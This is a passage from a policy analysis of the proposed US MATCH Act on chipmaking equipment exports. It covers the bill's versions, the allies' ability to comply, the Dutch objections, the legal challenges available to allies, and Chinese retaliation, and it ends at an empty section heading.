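The change to servicing could matter most to fabs that already own foreign machines. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that ending servicing could make Huawei's existing DUV machines obsolete within a few years, and that no other policy could do as much damage. This argument depends on BIS refusing the licences, which the substitute does not clearly require. ChinaTalk's doubts about servicing bans also apply here.

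The substitute specifies a presumption of denial for exports but only "licensing requirements" for servicing. However, officials would also have to certify each year that applications to service machines "are reviewed under the same standard", and this requirement directly follows a clause about the presumption of denial. It could mean that servicing applications face the same presumption, or only that American and allied officials must treat them alike.

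The Dutch government took the stricter view. Sjoerdsma (2026), the Dutch foreign trade minister, told parliament in June that the proposal would subject servicing to a presumption of denial. The House and Senate had separate texts at the time, and the minister may have been referring to the Senate's.

The substitute replaces the explicit mention of all immersion DUV machines with a reference to part of code 3B993, which covers ASML's 1970i and 1980i, and removes one of the technical conditions, apparently the overlay range. If so, it still covers every immersion machine. But it drops most of the rest of 3B993, so allied companies could keep selling many general-purpose tools to unlisted fabs that make older chips.

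The substitute also drops the reference to past owners and the long list of business links. It still covers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC if they were under American restrictions on 1 January 2026. It is unclear whether it covers all of a restricted company's factories or only the restricted ones, which would matter for SMIC's 28 nm fabs.

In other respects the substitute is tougher, or at least more explicit. It suggests that BIS could remove the exemptions that allied exporters have had since December 2024. It also suggests using the existing rule against servicing illegally exported goods, as the Select Committee had recommended. It would require BIS to write to the chief executives of foreign toolmakers, explaining their new obligations and the penalties for breaking them.

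The act would give American toolmakers some protection. The Commerce Department could not grant an extension that would harm their technological lead over allied competitors. Under a separate clause, nothing in the act directs the government to adopt controls that allies do not match in practice. That clause seems intended to prevent a repeat of October 2022, when American firms lost the right to make sales that Tokyo Electron could still make.

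The next table applies both versions to five sales, assuming that the seller's government has missed the deadline.

| Sale | December 2026 | Introduced bill | House substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML 1980i to a carmaker's plant making older chips | Dutch licence, case by case | Refused | Presumption of denial |
| General-purpose Japanese etcher to a Hua Hong fab making older chips | Usually no licence | Banned | Usually no new restriction |
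| Japanese vacuum pump with a chip inside, to a Chinese toolmaker | Usually no licence | Banned | Banned |
| Visit by a Dutch ASML engineer to an advanced SMIC fab | No licence | Refused | Licence required, policy unclear |
| Japanese etcher to an existing Samsung fab in China | Japanese rules apply | Exempt | Exempt |

Both versions treat the pump the same way, so Congress softened its position on Chinese chipmakers more than on Chinese toolmakers. That makes sense if the aim is to preserve the shortage of substitutes that the controls depend on.

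### Whether an ally could comply in time

The events of 2023 suggest that 150 days was unrealistic. Japan's rules took effect 177 days after the January understanding and the Dutch rules 217 days after, although both governments had already agreed to act. Japan took 289 days and the Netherlands 329 from the American rules of October 2022, when both still had to be persuaded. The substitute's 240 days would have been enough to write the rules but not to negotiate them as well. With the full extension, to day 300, Japan would have finished 11 days early and the Netherlands 29 days late.

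South Korea won its exemption from the Russia rules in only eight days in 2022, but BIS accepted a promise of future controls. The MATCH Act requires an ally's controls to be in force. A promise could at most help to justify an extension, and officials would have to certify that the ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps".

The Netherlands also lacks some of the legal powers it would need. It could add machines to its national list and refuse most licences, but it doesn't have its own list of barred buyers and has little control over services. A Dutch minister who wanted to comply might therefore be unable to stop a company from selling an unlisted pump to a Chinese toolmaker.

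Sjoerdsma also sees a conflict of principle. The minister told parliament that EU law requires officials to judge each application on its merits, and that "export control is not an export ban". A government can in theory review every application individually and still refuse nearly all of them, but it would find it hard to call this case-by-case review if it had promised Washington the result in advance.

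A long deadline gives Chinese fabs time to stockpile, as they did in 2023. Both versions mention this risk, but officials have to explain how they are preventing stockpiling only if they ask for an extension. If the president signed the bill on 20 December 2026, Chinese buyers would have until 19 May 2027 under the original and until 17 August under the substitute.

### Where the bill stood in December 2026

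Supporters decided to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, along with two bills on AI chips, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and a president who dislikes one provision has to accept it or veto the whole bill. By mid-October the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Negotiators from the two chambers then had to agree on a single text.

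The bill became more popular in November after press reports of suspected Chinese spying linked to the AI chipmaker Nvidia, as Stanciuc (2026) describes in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. Nvidia doesn't make chipmaking equipment, but the reports helped the whole group of bills. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time. Politico called this a significant endorsement, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott's approval was the last the three bills needed, and Bloomberg expected the text of the package within days, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

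The negotiated text will determine which version of the MATCH Act goes forward. News reports in November still described a 150-day deadline and a ban on servicing, as in the introduced bill. If negotiators chose the House substitute, allies would have three more months and ASML might be able to keep sending engineers to service its machines.

The White House is another obstacle because it opposes the three bills, according to Semafor. Three conservative groups, including Heritage Action, wrote to House leaders demanding that they keep the bills in the final package.

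That opposition could matter even after the bill became law, since the administration would have to carry it out. Neither version sets a penalty for missing the deadline. Both carry over a section of the 2018 export control law that shields most BIS decisions from the usual court review, so suing BIS for doing nothing would be difficult. The Trump administration has already declined to enforce the Biden administration's export rule on AI, the AI Diffusion Rule. An act of Congress would be harder to ignore than a predecessor's regulation, but an ally that could not stop the bill might reasonably ask the administration not to enforce it.

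### The Dutch campaign against the bill

The Dutch government began lobbying soon after the bill appeared. The prime minister and two other ministers raised it during the Dutch king and queen's visit to the United States, according to *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen* (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026), a set of parliamentary questions and answers. The ministers' main objection was that the United States would be making export policy for Dutch companies. They also warned that the bill could significantly reduce toolmakers' revenue and weaken their market position.

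Sjoerdsma returned to Washington in June and seemed mainly irritated after the talks, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). The minister was more diplomatic in written answers that month, accepting that uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology were a security concern and describing the Dutch approach as "surgical". Asked how the Netherlands could protect its companies, he noted that EU law offers several ways to soften the effects of other countries' extraterritorial rules, but would not speculate about using any of them.

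The Dutch government's tone hardened as the vote approached. On 18 November the foreign ministry told Politico that such measures were "unacceptable between partners". Eight days later Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). The cabinet was working closely with the European Commission because the bill would affect the whole EU, and was preparing in case it passed.

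In early December the Dutch parliament wrote to American lawmakers, arguing that the bill could undermine the technological advantage it was meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten, appearing with President Emmanuel Macron of France in Paris, called the bill "extremely unwise". He then announced a direct appeal to Congress, which The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported on 5 December. Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that China has also objected, calling the bills a threat to global supply chains.

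### What the toolmakers could lose

Sjoerdsma warned that ASML might be unable to do any business in China. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026. At the July to September rate, its Chinese revenue would be nearly €11 billion a year. The text of the bill suggests a smaller loss. Neither version bans all dry lithography machines, so ASML could still sell dry machines to many fabs that make older chips. But it would lose its immersion sales to Chinese-owned fabs, and perhaps much of its income from maintaining the machines it has already sold them.

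ASML could bear even the larger loss. Its revenue from July to September 2026 was €11.7 billion, and its profit was €5 billion, more than twice the profit of a year earlier. This weakens the commercial case against the bill but does not affect the Dutch objection about who decides.

Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, argued in October that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to develop their own tools faster. ASML has an interest in saying so, but the argument fits its chief executive's remark that Chinese lithography firms lacked motivation. If Chinese fabs can buy a 1980i, they have little reason to help a local company perfect an inferior machine. But the same argument would apply to the EUV ban, and seven years without EUV sales have not produced a Chinese competitor in high volume.

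The difference between the two versions is probably worth more to Tokyo Electron than to ASML. Tokyo Electron made 44 per cent of its 2024 revenue in China, and it sells many of the general-purpose machines that the substitute would not restrict.

American toolmakers could also lose some Chinese sales, because both versions of the bill would tighten the rules for American equipment. But by 2024 they were selling far less than ASML and Tokyo Electron to buyers already under American restrictions. Applying the same rules to everyone would therefore take more business from the foreign firms, at least among those buyers.

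### Does a deadline make an ally more likely to agree?

The case for a deadline is that earlier threats did not stay credible for long. In the summer of 2024, American officials weakened their threat by suggesting that they would exempt the main allies. An allied government that expects Washington to back down has little reason to give up sales.

An invented example shows how a law could change this. Suppose strict controls would cost the Netherlands 6 in lost sales, whoever imposed them. If the United States imposed them, the Dutch would lose another 3, because they would no longer control their own exports and their companies would face American fines. The Dutch therefore lose 6 if they match the controls. If they refuse, they lose 9 if Washington carries out its threat and nothing if it doesn't, so they should refuse if they think the chance of American action is below two thirds. A statute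 with a deadline might persuade them that the chance is higher, where an official's warning might not.

The example also shows how a deadline can fail. Suppose China would punish the Netherlands for adopting the controls itself, causing a loss of 4, but would be more forgiving if the United States forced them on ASML. The Dutch would then lose 10 by matching the controls and at most 9 by refusing, even if the United States were certain to act, so they would do better to wait and blame Washington. The United States would get its controls, but Dutch customs officers would not enforce them.

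The deadline would also take some flexibility away from American negotiators. In the bargain over the 1970i and 1980i, they asked the Dutch to control only those two models. Under the MATCH Act, BIS could lift the new controls only after an ally had adopted all the required restrictions. If a government controlled every machine on the list but would not restrict parts for Chinese toolmakers, BIS could not lift them. The "same practical effect" clause leaves some room for interpretation, but it does not let officials trade one restriction for another.

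Public threats can also make it harder for an ally to give in. Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands would not be dictated to, so adopting the American list five months later would be embarrassing for him. The three governments avoided this problem in 2023 by keeping their understanding secret. Congress can't do the same, because the deadline and the test would be in a published law.

The bill may already have had some effect as a threat. American negotiators can tell their Dutch and Japanese counterparts that Congress will impose something worse if they don't agree to a more limited deal. That argument is strongest before the bill passes, while a deal could still influence the final text. So far the Dutch have responded by lobbying Congress instead, which suggests they still think they can stop or soften the bill.

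### Pax Silica

The United States has also tried to attract allies with benefits. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 as a coalition of countries that would build AI supply chains together, from minerals to finished chips. Members can expect joint projects, investment and closer ties with American technology companies.

In the earlier example of two countries that sell etchers, a large enough reward for withholding them would have worked just as well as a penalty. A reward also causes less resentment, and a government can accept it without appearing to give in. But a reward changes an ally's export policy only if the ally must restrict exports to get it.

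Pax Silica does not seem to set that condition for chipmaking equipment. The Netherlands joined in June 2026, the same month Sjoerdsma lobbied in Washington against the MATCH Act. The Dutch government could receive the benefits of membership while refusing the controls Congress wanted.

Combining incentives with threats might be more effective. The United States could reserve some investment or technology for members that restrict servicing and parts, and threaten to use the foreign direct product rule only against those that refuse. The MATCH Act asks officials to assess what incentives would be needed, so its drafters evidently considered this. But the bill sets a date only for the penalties, so an allied government would see much more clearly what it could lose than what it could gain.

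## The allies' objections and the legal defences open to them

Dutch ministers call the MATCH Act unacceptable because they dispute America's right to regulate a Dutch company's sales to China, want to set their own export policy, and fear for ASML's business. Their preference for "surgical" controls suggests they also have some doubt about how dangerous machines for older chips are.

The allies' complaints are largely about future restrictions. BIS has exempted exporters in the Netherlands and Japan from most of its licence requirements on chipmaking equipment since December 2024, but it still claims the power to impose them.

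### When a government may regulate conduct abroad

International law lets a government regulate almost anything that happens on its own territory. To regulate foreigners in another country, it needs what lawyers call a genuine connection to the person, property or conduct. *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law* (Voetelink, 2023) sets out the connections that governments generally recognise. The table applies them to the earlier example of a Japanese company that sells China an etcher containing a Taiwanese chip.

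| Ground | What a government may regulate | Does it cover the etcher? |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Conduct at least partly within its borders | No, the company builds the etcher in Japan and ships it to China |
| Effects | Conduct abroad with a direct, substantial and foreseeable economic effect at home | Probably not |
| Nationality | Its own citizens and companies, wherever they are | No, the seller is Japanese |
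| Nationality of the victim | Some crimes against its citizens, mainly terrorism | No |
| Protection of vital interests | Threats from abroad to its security or basic functions, such as spying or forging its currency | Disputed |
| Universal jurisdiction | Crimes such as piracy, slavery and war crimes | No |

Most American chip controls easily fit an established ground for jurisdiction. In *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (Part II)*, the American law professor Dodge (2023) notes that the United States can restrict exports from its own territory and forbid American engineers to help Chinese fabs. Dodge has doubts only about the foreign direct product rule, because the origin of a technology is not an established reason for regulating the foreigners who use it.

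American courts developed the effects ground in competition cases. One could argue that it covers the etcher because Lam loses an order when Tokyo Electron fills it. But Lam loses it because of the American ban, so the United States would be relying on harm it had caused itself. The effect on American security is more serious but more remote, since it would occur only if the fab made chips with the etcher and someone then used those chips in a weapon or a military AI system.

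### The gas pipeline dispute of 1982

The United States and its allies fought over the same question in 1982, when European companies were supplying equipment for a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. President Reagan had banned American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union in December 1981. In June 1982 he extended the ban to equipment made by American companies' foreign subsidiaries and by other foreign companies under American licences. Reagan told Congress that the aim was to advance reconciliation in Poland, where the communist government had imposed martial law (Reagan Library, 1982).

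The European Community, the EU's predecessor, sent Washington a legal protest that August. The protest, *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982), rejects each possible ground for American jurisdiction. The United States could not rely on territory, because the companies were acting in Europe. It could not rely on nationality either, because the International Court of Justice had looked mainly to where a company was incorporated and had its registered office. A French subsidiary of an American company was therefore French. The Community added that goods and technology have no nationality, so a machine does not stay American after it leaves the United States.

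The Community also argued that a sale to Siberia had no direct effect on American trade. It said the United States could not claim to be protecting its security, because Reagan had used the foreign policy section of the export law rather than the national security section.

Some European companies had promised in contracts to follow American export rules. The Community replied that a private contract could not give the United States powers that international law denied it. It also pointed to a double standard, since American law limited how far American companies could join other countries' boycotts.

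The United States enforced the ban anyway. The Commerce Department denied export privileges to subsidiaries in France, Italy, West Germany and Britain (U.S. Department of Commerce, *International Trade Administration, Department of Commerce Orders to U.S. Foreign Subsidiaries*, 1982). Britain responded by using a 1980 law that let it forbid companies to obey foreign orders.

The dispute reached a Dutch court because of a contract for geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground. Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, had agreed to sell them to a French company for use in the Soviet Union. It refused to deliver because of the American ban, and the buyer sued. According to the summary of *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1992), the court considered nationality, effects and the protection of vital interests, and whether Dutch law required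 it to apply the American rules. On 17 September 1982 it ordered Sensor to honour the contract. Voetelink (2022), in *Limits on the Extraterritoriality of United States Export Control and Sanctions Legislation*, calls this the only recorded court case on how the pipeline rules applied.

A Chinese chipmaker could try the same argument today by suing a Dutch supplier that refused an order only because of American rules, but it could win only if Dutch law allowed the sale. The Netherlands now requires a licence for every immersion DUV machine, so the government could block such a case over a 1980i by refusing the licence. A dispute over a part that is not on the control list would be closer to the Sensor case. Even if a Dutch court ordered delivery, it could not stop BIS from punishing the supplier in the United States.

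Diplomats ended the pipeline dispute by negotiating an agreement between the United States and its allies on trade with the Soviet Union. Reagan lifted the controls on 13 November, 144 days after the Commerce Department had extended them. The United States did not give up its claim to regulate foreign goods, however, and the original foreign direct product rule, from 1959, stayed in force.

### Whether national security can justify the rule

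The United States now gives national security as a reason for its foreign direct product rules, so the Community's objection on that point no longer works. Voetelink, who teaches law at the Netherlands Defence Academy, suggests that American officials may have learned to do this from the pipeline dispute.

In the 2023 article, Voetelink concludes that the protection of vital interests can justify the rules in principle. Voetelink accepts the Community's point that a machine has no nationality, which leaves security as the most plausible ground, and finds that the United States based each rule at least partly on a security concern. For the October 2022 rules on China, the concern was that advanced chips and AI would help China develop weapons and improve its military planning. China's policy of sharing civilian technology with its armed forces makes this concern more plausible.

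Voetelink admits that restricting another country's progress in AI differs greatly from punishing spies and forgers, the traditional uses of this ground. A government could also abuse it by defining its security too broadly. Voetelink therefore advises the United States to explain how each rule protects it, and thinks a good explanation would persuade other governments more than exemptions do. In the 2022 chapter, Voetelink was more sceptical and argued that security could not justify most American export controls, because they cover many goods that pose no threat.

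Dodge disagrees with the later article and finds that none of the traditional grounds applies. Teter's *Out of Control* (2026), a comment in a University of Chicago law journal, takes a middle position. It accepts a narrow rule aimed at dangerous products or buyers but argues that the rule has grown too broad for the security justification to be credible.

Teter's main evidence is that the rules for companies marked with Footnote 1, 4 or 5 can cover products that the United States does not consider sensitive, such as an old laptop or a robot vacuum cleaner. This is a good criticism of the Huawei rule under Footnote 1, but a poor one of the Footnote 5 rule, which covers only listed types of chipmaking equipment. The MATCH Act would make the criticism much stronger, because its restrictions on certain Chinese factories cover even vacuum pumps.

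Teter also cites the rule extending Entity List restrictions to companies that listed firms own, which the United States suspended in return for China easing its limits on rare earth exports. On this view, a government that trades away a security rule for an economic concession does not believe the rule is necessary. That goes a little too far, since a government can sincerely value a rule and still give it up for something it values more. Rare earths also have military uses, so the concession was not purely economic. But the trade makes it harder to argue that the rule protected a vital interest.

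Whether the origin of a technology can justify jurisdiction may depend partly on how other governments react, because the international law on this question comes from what states do and accept. Dodge observed in 2023 that Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had not protested against the October 2022 rules, unlike the Europeans in 1982. If they stayed silent, origin might become an accepted ground for jurisdiction. But their silence was weak evidence of consent, because those rules did not cover the machines that Dutch and Japanese companies sold. The Dutch and the European Commission have now objected to the MATCH Act, so the United States can no longer easily claim that its allies accept the principle.

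A ruling against the foreign direct product rule would still leave allied toolmakers exposed to American pressure. The United States could refuse to export American parts to ASML unless ASML stopped certain sales to China, and justify this by its power over its own territory. One of the methods in the MATCH Act works this way. The European Community might have called such a condition a misuse of contracts, but Voetelink suggests that export controls have probably caused so few disputes because foreign buyers consent to American terms.

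### Who should decide what an ally exports

The sovereignty objection would remain even if everyone agreed that the rule was legal. If BIS refuses a licence to a Dutch company, Dutch voters can't remove the officials responsible, and the Dutch government can't overrule them. The European Community complained in 1982 that the United States was making European companies carry out American trade policy. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper People's Daily, reports that the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, made a similar point in Beijing in November 2026.

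CSIS argues that tariffs and threats against a NATO ally have made it harder for European governments to justify working more closely with Washington. The Netherlands and Japan each controlled goods outside the Wassenaar Arrangement on their own in 2023, although CSIS claims they can't. They have the power to act but need political support at home.

The best reply to the allies' objections is that one ally's sales can undo another's policy. If the United States refuses to sell SMIC an etcher but Japan allows its own firms to sell one, Japan has in effect decided for both countries. Any military consequences would affect every member of the alliance. The Dutch defence ministry made much the same argument in its 2020 memo.

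The argument for deciding together is strong, but it doesn't justify giving the United States the last word when allies disagree about a particular sale. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said in November 2026 that Europe's controls had no "leakage", according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Yet the House Select Committee on the CCP had found a sharp rise in ASML's sales to companies under American restrictions. Both claims can be true because the two sides measure leakage against different lists, and the Dutch government had not barred most of those companies.

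Exempting allies that adopt equivalent controls solves only part of this problem. The ally's own officials issue the licences and its courts hear appeals, which matters to companies. But if Washington withdraws the exemption whenever the ally approves a sale that BIS would have refused, the ally is still only administering American policy.

### Whether the controls favour American firms

CSIS warns that the MATCH Act could sharply reduce the market share of an allied "champion". ASML earned 27 per cent of its 2025 revenue in China and about 16 per cent in the United States, so it could not easily replace lost Chinese sales with American orders.

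The bill's supporters have the opposite complaint. They say existing controls put American toolmakers at a disadvantage, and they want foreign competitors to face the same restrictions. Suppose Lam and Tokyo Electron each sell a Chinese fab $100 million of etchers a year. The United States bans Lam's sales, and Tokyo Electron takes the whole $200 million. If a new rule then bans both companies' sales, Lam's managers will see it as restoring fairness, while Tokyo Electron's will see a foreign government taking away $200 million a year. Each company will have lost $100 million a year compared with its sales before the first ban.

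On that comparison, equal rules don't favour the American firm. The complaint is weaker still in lithography, because ASML has no large American competitor to take its orders. It is stronger in etching and deposition only if the United States applies its rules unequally.

Allied companies have some reason to worry about whether BIS would treat them fairly. Under the MATCH Act, BIS could end up deciding applications from Tokyo Electron as well as from Lam, and Tokyo Electron would have to trust its main competitors' government. BIS has approved many sales to SMIC, so its exceptions can be worth a lot of money. The House substitute's clause protecting American toolmakers' technological lead also makes the bill harder to defend as purely a security measure.

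In 1982 the European Community raised the question of compensation, arguing that European contractors were paying for American foreign policy and that some subcontractors with no connection to American technology might go out of business. The MATCH Act provides no compensation either. Zeiss, which makes ASML's optics, has warned that the bill would put a disproportionate burden on European technology companies, according to Xinhua. One answer is that American toolmakers also lose sales under the controls, but they have representatives in Congress who can vote on those controls.

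### Whether older machines are a security matter

A fab can use the 1980i to make chips for cars and household appliances or, with multi-patterning, 7 nm processors. Supporters of a ban emphasise the machine's capabilities, since a buyer may lie about its plans or change them later, while opponents emphasise how most buyers use it. The House committee suspected misuse of the 1980i but did not confirm any.

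The Dutch government accepted part of the American argument when it began licensing the 1970i and 1980i on security grounds, so it can't easily claim that the machines are harmless. It disagrees with Congress about whether officials can tell a safe buyer from a dangerous one. Reviewing each order does less damage to trade than a general ban, but a ban is easier to justify if officials can't make that distinction because a fab can switch to advanced chips after delivery.

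CSIS warns that cutting off equipment and servicing for CXMT and YMTC would also push up memory prices, which already rose about 90 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. This would make the data centres that the United States and Europe want to build more expensive. The counterargument is that the same restrictions could hinder CXMT's plans to make high-bandwidth memory for AI processors, a product that Washington considers sensitive.

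Some people also worry about depending on China for older chips. China's dispute with the Netherlands over the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025 disrupted supplies so badly that Honda had to shut factories in Mexico, according to CSIS, which suggests that even simple chips can be important to a country's economy. But dependence on China is a different reason for restricting machines, and it fits less easily with the legal ground of protecting vital interests, which usually concerns threats such as spying.

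CSIS favours selling China more equipment. It estimates that Chinese lithography machines meet only about 1 per cent of the country's needs, and argues that China's dependence on foreign suppliers gives the United States and its allies leverage. That leverage works only if they are willing to stop selling at some point, and Chinese fabs can use the machines to make chips until then.

### Diplomatic protest

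A government that objects to an American rule usually starts with a formal protest explaining why the rule is illegal. It can then gather support from other governments and offer Washington a compromise. This approach worked within months in 1982. On 30 November 2026, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch objections to the MATCH Act at a meeting of EU trade ministers, and Šefčovič said that controls between allies must be "agreed, not imposed".

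The United States does not have to act on its allies' objections. Reagan could withdraw the pipeline rules because the executive branch had written them, but only Congress could repeal the MATCH Act once enacted. According to a Reuters report relayed by Ma (2026) in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, the Dutch government plans to ask the administration not to enforce the bill if it passes, and would consider countermeasures with the EU. A protest is useful even if it fails, because it prevents other countries from treating a government's silence as consent.

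### The EU blocking statute

The EU adopted its blocking statute in 1996 after Congress passed the Helms-Burton Act, which allowed Americans to sue foreign companies over property that Cuba had confiscated. Under the statute, a European company must report when a listed foreign law affects it and must not comply with that law. European courts may not enforce foreign judgments based on a listed law, and a company that loses money because of such a judgment can sue to recover the loss.

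The EU blocking statute applies only to laws named in its annex. The laws listed in 1996 and those added in 2018 concern American sanctions, mainly on Cuba and Iran, and do not include the Export Administration Regulations. ASML can therefore obey the foreign direct product rule without breaking the statute. The Commission could propose an amendment to the annex, as it did in 2018 when the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran.

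Listing the American rules might make ASML's position worse. The company would face European penalties for obeying them and American penalties for ignoring them, while still needing American parts. The statute lets the Commission authorise a company to comply with a foreign law if refusing would cause serious damage. ASML would have a good case for authorisation, but if the Commission granted it, the listing would achieve little.

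The EU did not need to use the blocking statute in the statute's first two decades, because it settled the original dispute with Washington. The 2018 additions made the statute relevant in court. *Risk of violating US sanctions as a ground for force majeure* (2021), an article by the Dutch law firm Kneppelhout, discusses a Rotterdam case about whether American sanctions affected a company's duty to carry out an inspection contract. Companies often give in long before a case reaches court. Voetelink recounts that the pipe-laying company Allseas stopped work on the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline almost immediately when the United States threatened sanctions. China has had rules similar to the blocking statute since 2021.

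### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU created its Anti-Coercion Instrument in 2023 for cases in which a foreign government uses or threatens trade measures to force a policy on the EU or a member state. The MATCH Act's deadline for allied governments seems to fit this description.

The European Commission first investigates, and national governments then vote in the Council on whether coercion is taking place. If they find that it is, the EU tries to negotiate. If negotiation fails, the Commission can adopt countermeasures such as tariffs or limits on access to public contracts.

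GTPO's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a November 2026 policy paper, argues that political hesitation blocks the process at the Council vote, before anyone has discussed a countermeasure. A finding of coercion needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. The Netherlands and the five countries that backed it in November have about 45 per cent. They would need at least nine more governments, and formally accusing the United States of coercion is a much bigger step than objecting to an American bill. GTPO proposes that the Commission make the finding and governments keep control of the response.

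### A case at the World Trade Organization

A government can also take the United States to the World Trade Organization (WTO). It first asks for consultations and, if they fail, requests a panel to rule on the dispute. The United States would almost certainly rely on an exception in world trade law for essential security interests. In 2019, a panel ruling on Ukraine's case against Russia said that governments can generally define these interests for themselves but must do so in good faith. The EU could use Teter's evidence about the deal with China to argue that the United States had not defined its interests in good faith.

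An ally that won a WTO case against the United States might gain little from it. The losing side can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which can't hear cases because the United States has blocked the appointment of its judges for years. A panel's ruling has no effect while an appeal is pending, so the United States could appeal a loss and leave the case unresolved indefinitely.

A WTO complaint can still be useful in negotiations. The EU filed one against the Helms-Burton Act in 1996, then dropped it in April 1997 when the United States agreed to keep suspending the part of the act that allowed lawsuits. The suspension lasted until May 2019. A case at the International Court of Justice is even less promising, because the United States withdrew from the court's compulsory jurisdiction in the 1980s and would have to consent.

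### A challenge in an American court

A foreign government can't sue the United States in an American court unless the United States consents, and American law doesn't let companies sue over violations of WTO agreements. A company could argue instead that BIS has exceeded the powers Congress gave it in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act covers goods "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", and under an old rule of interpretation, judges should avoid reading a law in a way that violates international law if another reading is possible. Teter argues that judges should therefore read the act as allowing BIS to regulate foreign goods only where international law permits it.

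The company would have to show that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers and broken a clear, mandatory prohibition in the act. A federal appeals court has compared this kind of claim to a "Hail Mary" pass, a desperate long throw in American football. In 2022 the same court ruled against a Chinese textile company that challenged its place on the Entity List, and read BIS's powers broadly. That case was about human rights abuses, so it does not settle whether the foreign direct product rule is legal.

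A company that BIS has fined can ask a court to review the penalty. This would give judges a specific sale to consider, but the company would first have to break the rule and risk losing its American suppliers. Seagate and Bosch both settled instead. ASML and Tokyo Electron might struggle to show that the current equipment rules harm them, since BIS exempts most of their shipments from the Netherlands and Japan. A toolmaker in Singapore or South Korea that had lost a sale would have a better claim.

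The MATCH Act would considerably weaken the argument about BIS's powers. American judges try to interpret an unclear statute consistently with international law, but they apply a clear one even if it violates international law. If Congress expressly ordered BIS to control exports from the Netherlands, ASML could no longer argue that Congress never gave BIS that power.

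## Retaliation against allies and the removal of American parts

China can punish an ally that gives in to American pressure and joins the controls, because it buys the machines that the ally would stop selling and supplies materials that the ally's factories need. The pressure can also weaken the coalition by giving toolmakers a reason to remove the American parts that bring their machines under US rules, and by giving Chinese toolmakers customers who would otherwise buy from abroad.

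### Which Chinese measures answer chip controls

China has restricted exports several times since 2023, and some of these restrictions had little to do with chips. The table lists the most likely trigger for each restriction.

| Chinese measure | Who it affected | Likely trigger | Link to controls on chipmaking equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium, 2023 | All foreign buyers | American, Dutch and Japanese chip controls | Probable, judging by the timing |
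| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, December 2024 | United States | The BIS rules of 2 December | Direct |
| Licences for some rare earths, April 2025 | All foreign buyers | American tariffs | Weak |
| Ban on exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, October 2025 | A Dutch chipmaker and its customers | Dutch intervention in the company | Indirect, through the Entity List |
| Rule on foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths, October 2025 | All foreign makers of the listed goods | The extension of the Entity List to subsidiaries | Indirect |
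| Ban on dual-use goods with military uses, January 2026 | Japan | Japanese remarks about Taiwan | None stated |

In early July 2023, China announced that it would require export licences for gallium and germanium, metals used in some specialised chips. China dominates the supply of both. The announcement came a few days after the Dutch government published its equipment rule and shortly before Japan's took effect. The requirement applied to every country, so it did not single out the Netherlands and Japan.

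China openly imposed the December 2024 ban in response to the American rules, according to Friedman, O'Casey and Xing (2024) in *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*. The ban targeted the United States, not the Netherlands or Japan. China later suspended it under a trade truce, and in November 2026 extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury notes that the truce left in place a separate ban on supplying the American military.

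### Warnings to Japan

In 2024 senior Chinese officials repeatedly told their Japanese counterparts that China would retaliate severely if Japan further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment. *China promises retiliation if Japan expands its chip export controls* (Leonard, Hawkins and Mochizuki, 2024) also reports that Toyota privately warned the Japanese government that China could retaliate by cutting off minerals that carmakers need.

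The threat to Toyota could be effective because Toyota doesn't make chipmaking machines. China would hurt its own fabs by punishing Tokyo Electron, but it can do without most of what Toyota sells. Toyota also has influence over Japanese chip policy, partly because it has invested in TSMC's new factory in Japan. By threatening an industry with no stake in equipment sales, China can get a second group of companies to lobby against the controls.

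Japan had reason to take the warning seriously. In 2010, after a clash in disputed waters, China temporarily stopped sending Japan rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets. The stoppage shook Japanese electronics companies and threatened the world's supply of these magnets.

Later events are weak evidence that China meant its 2024 warnings. Japan tightened some of its equipment controls that September and added many more machines in May 2025, but China did not begin restricting mineral exports to Japan until late 2025. However, Japan still hasn't restricted engineers' visits to Chinese fabs, and the warnings may be part of the reason.

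### The mineral cut-off over Taiwan

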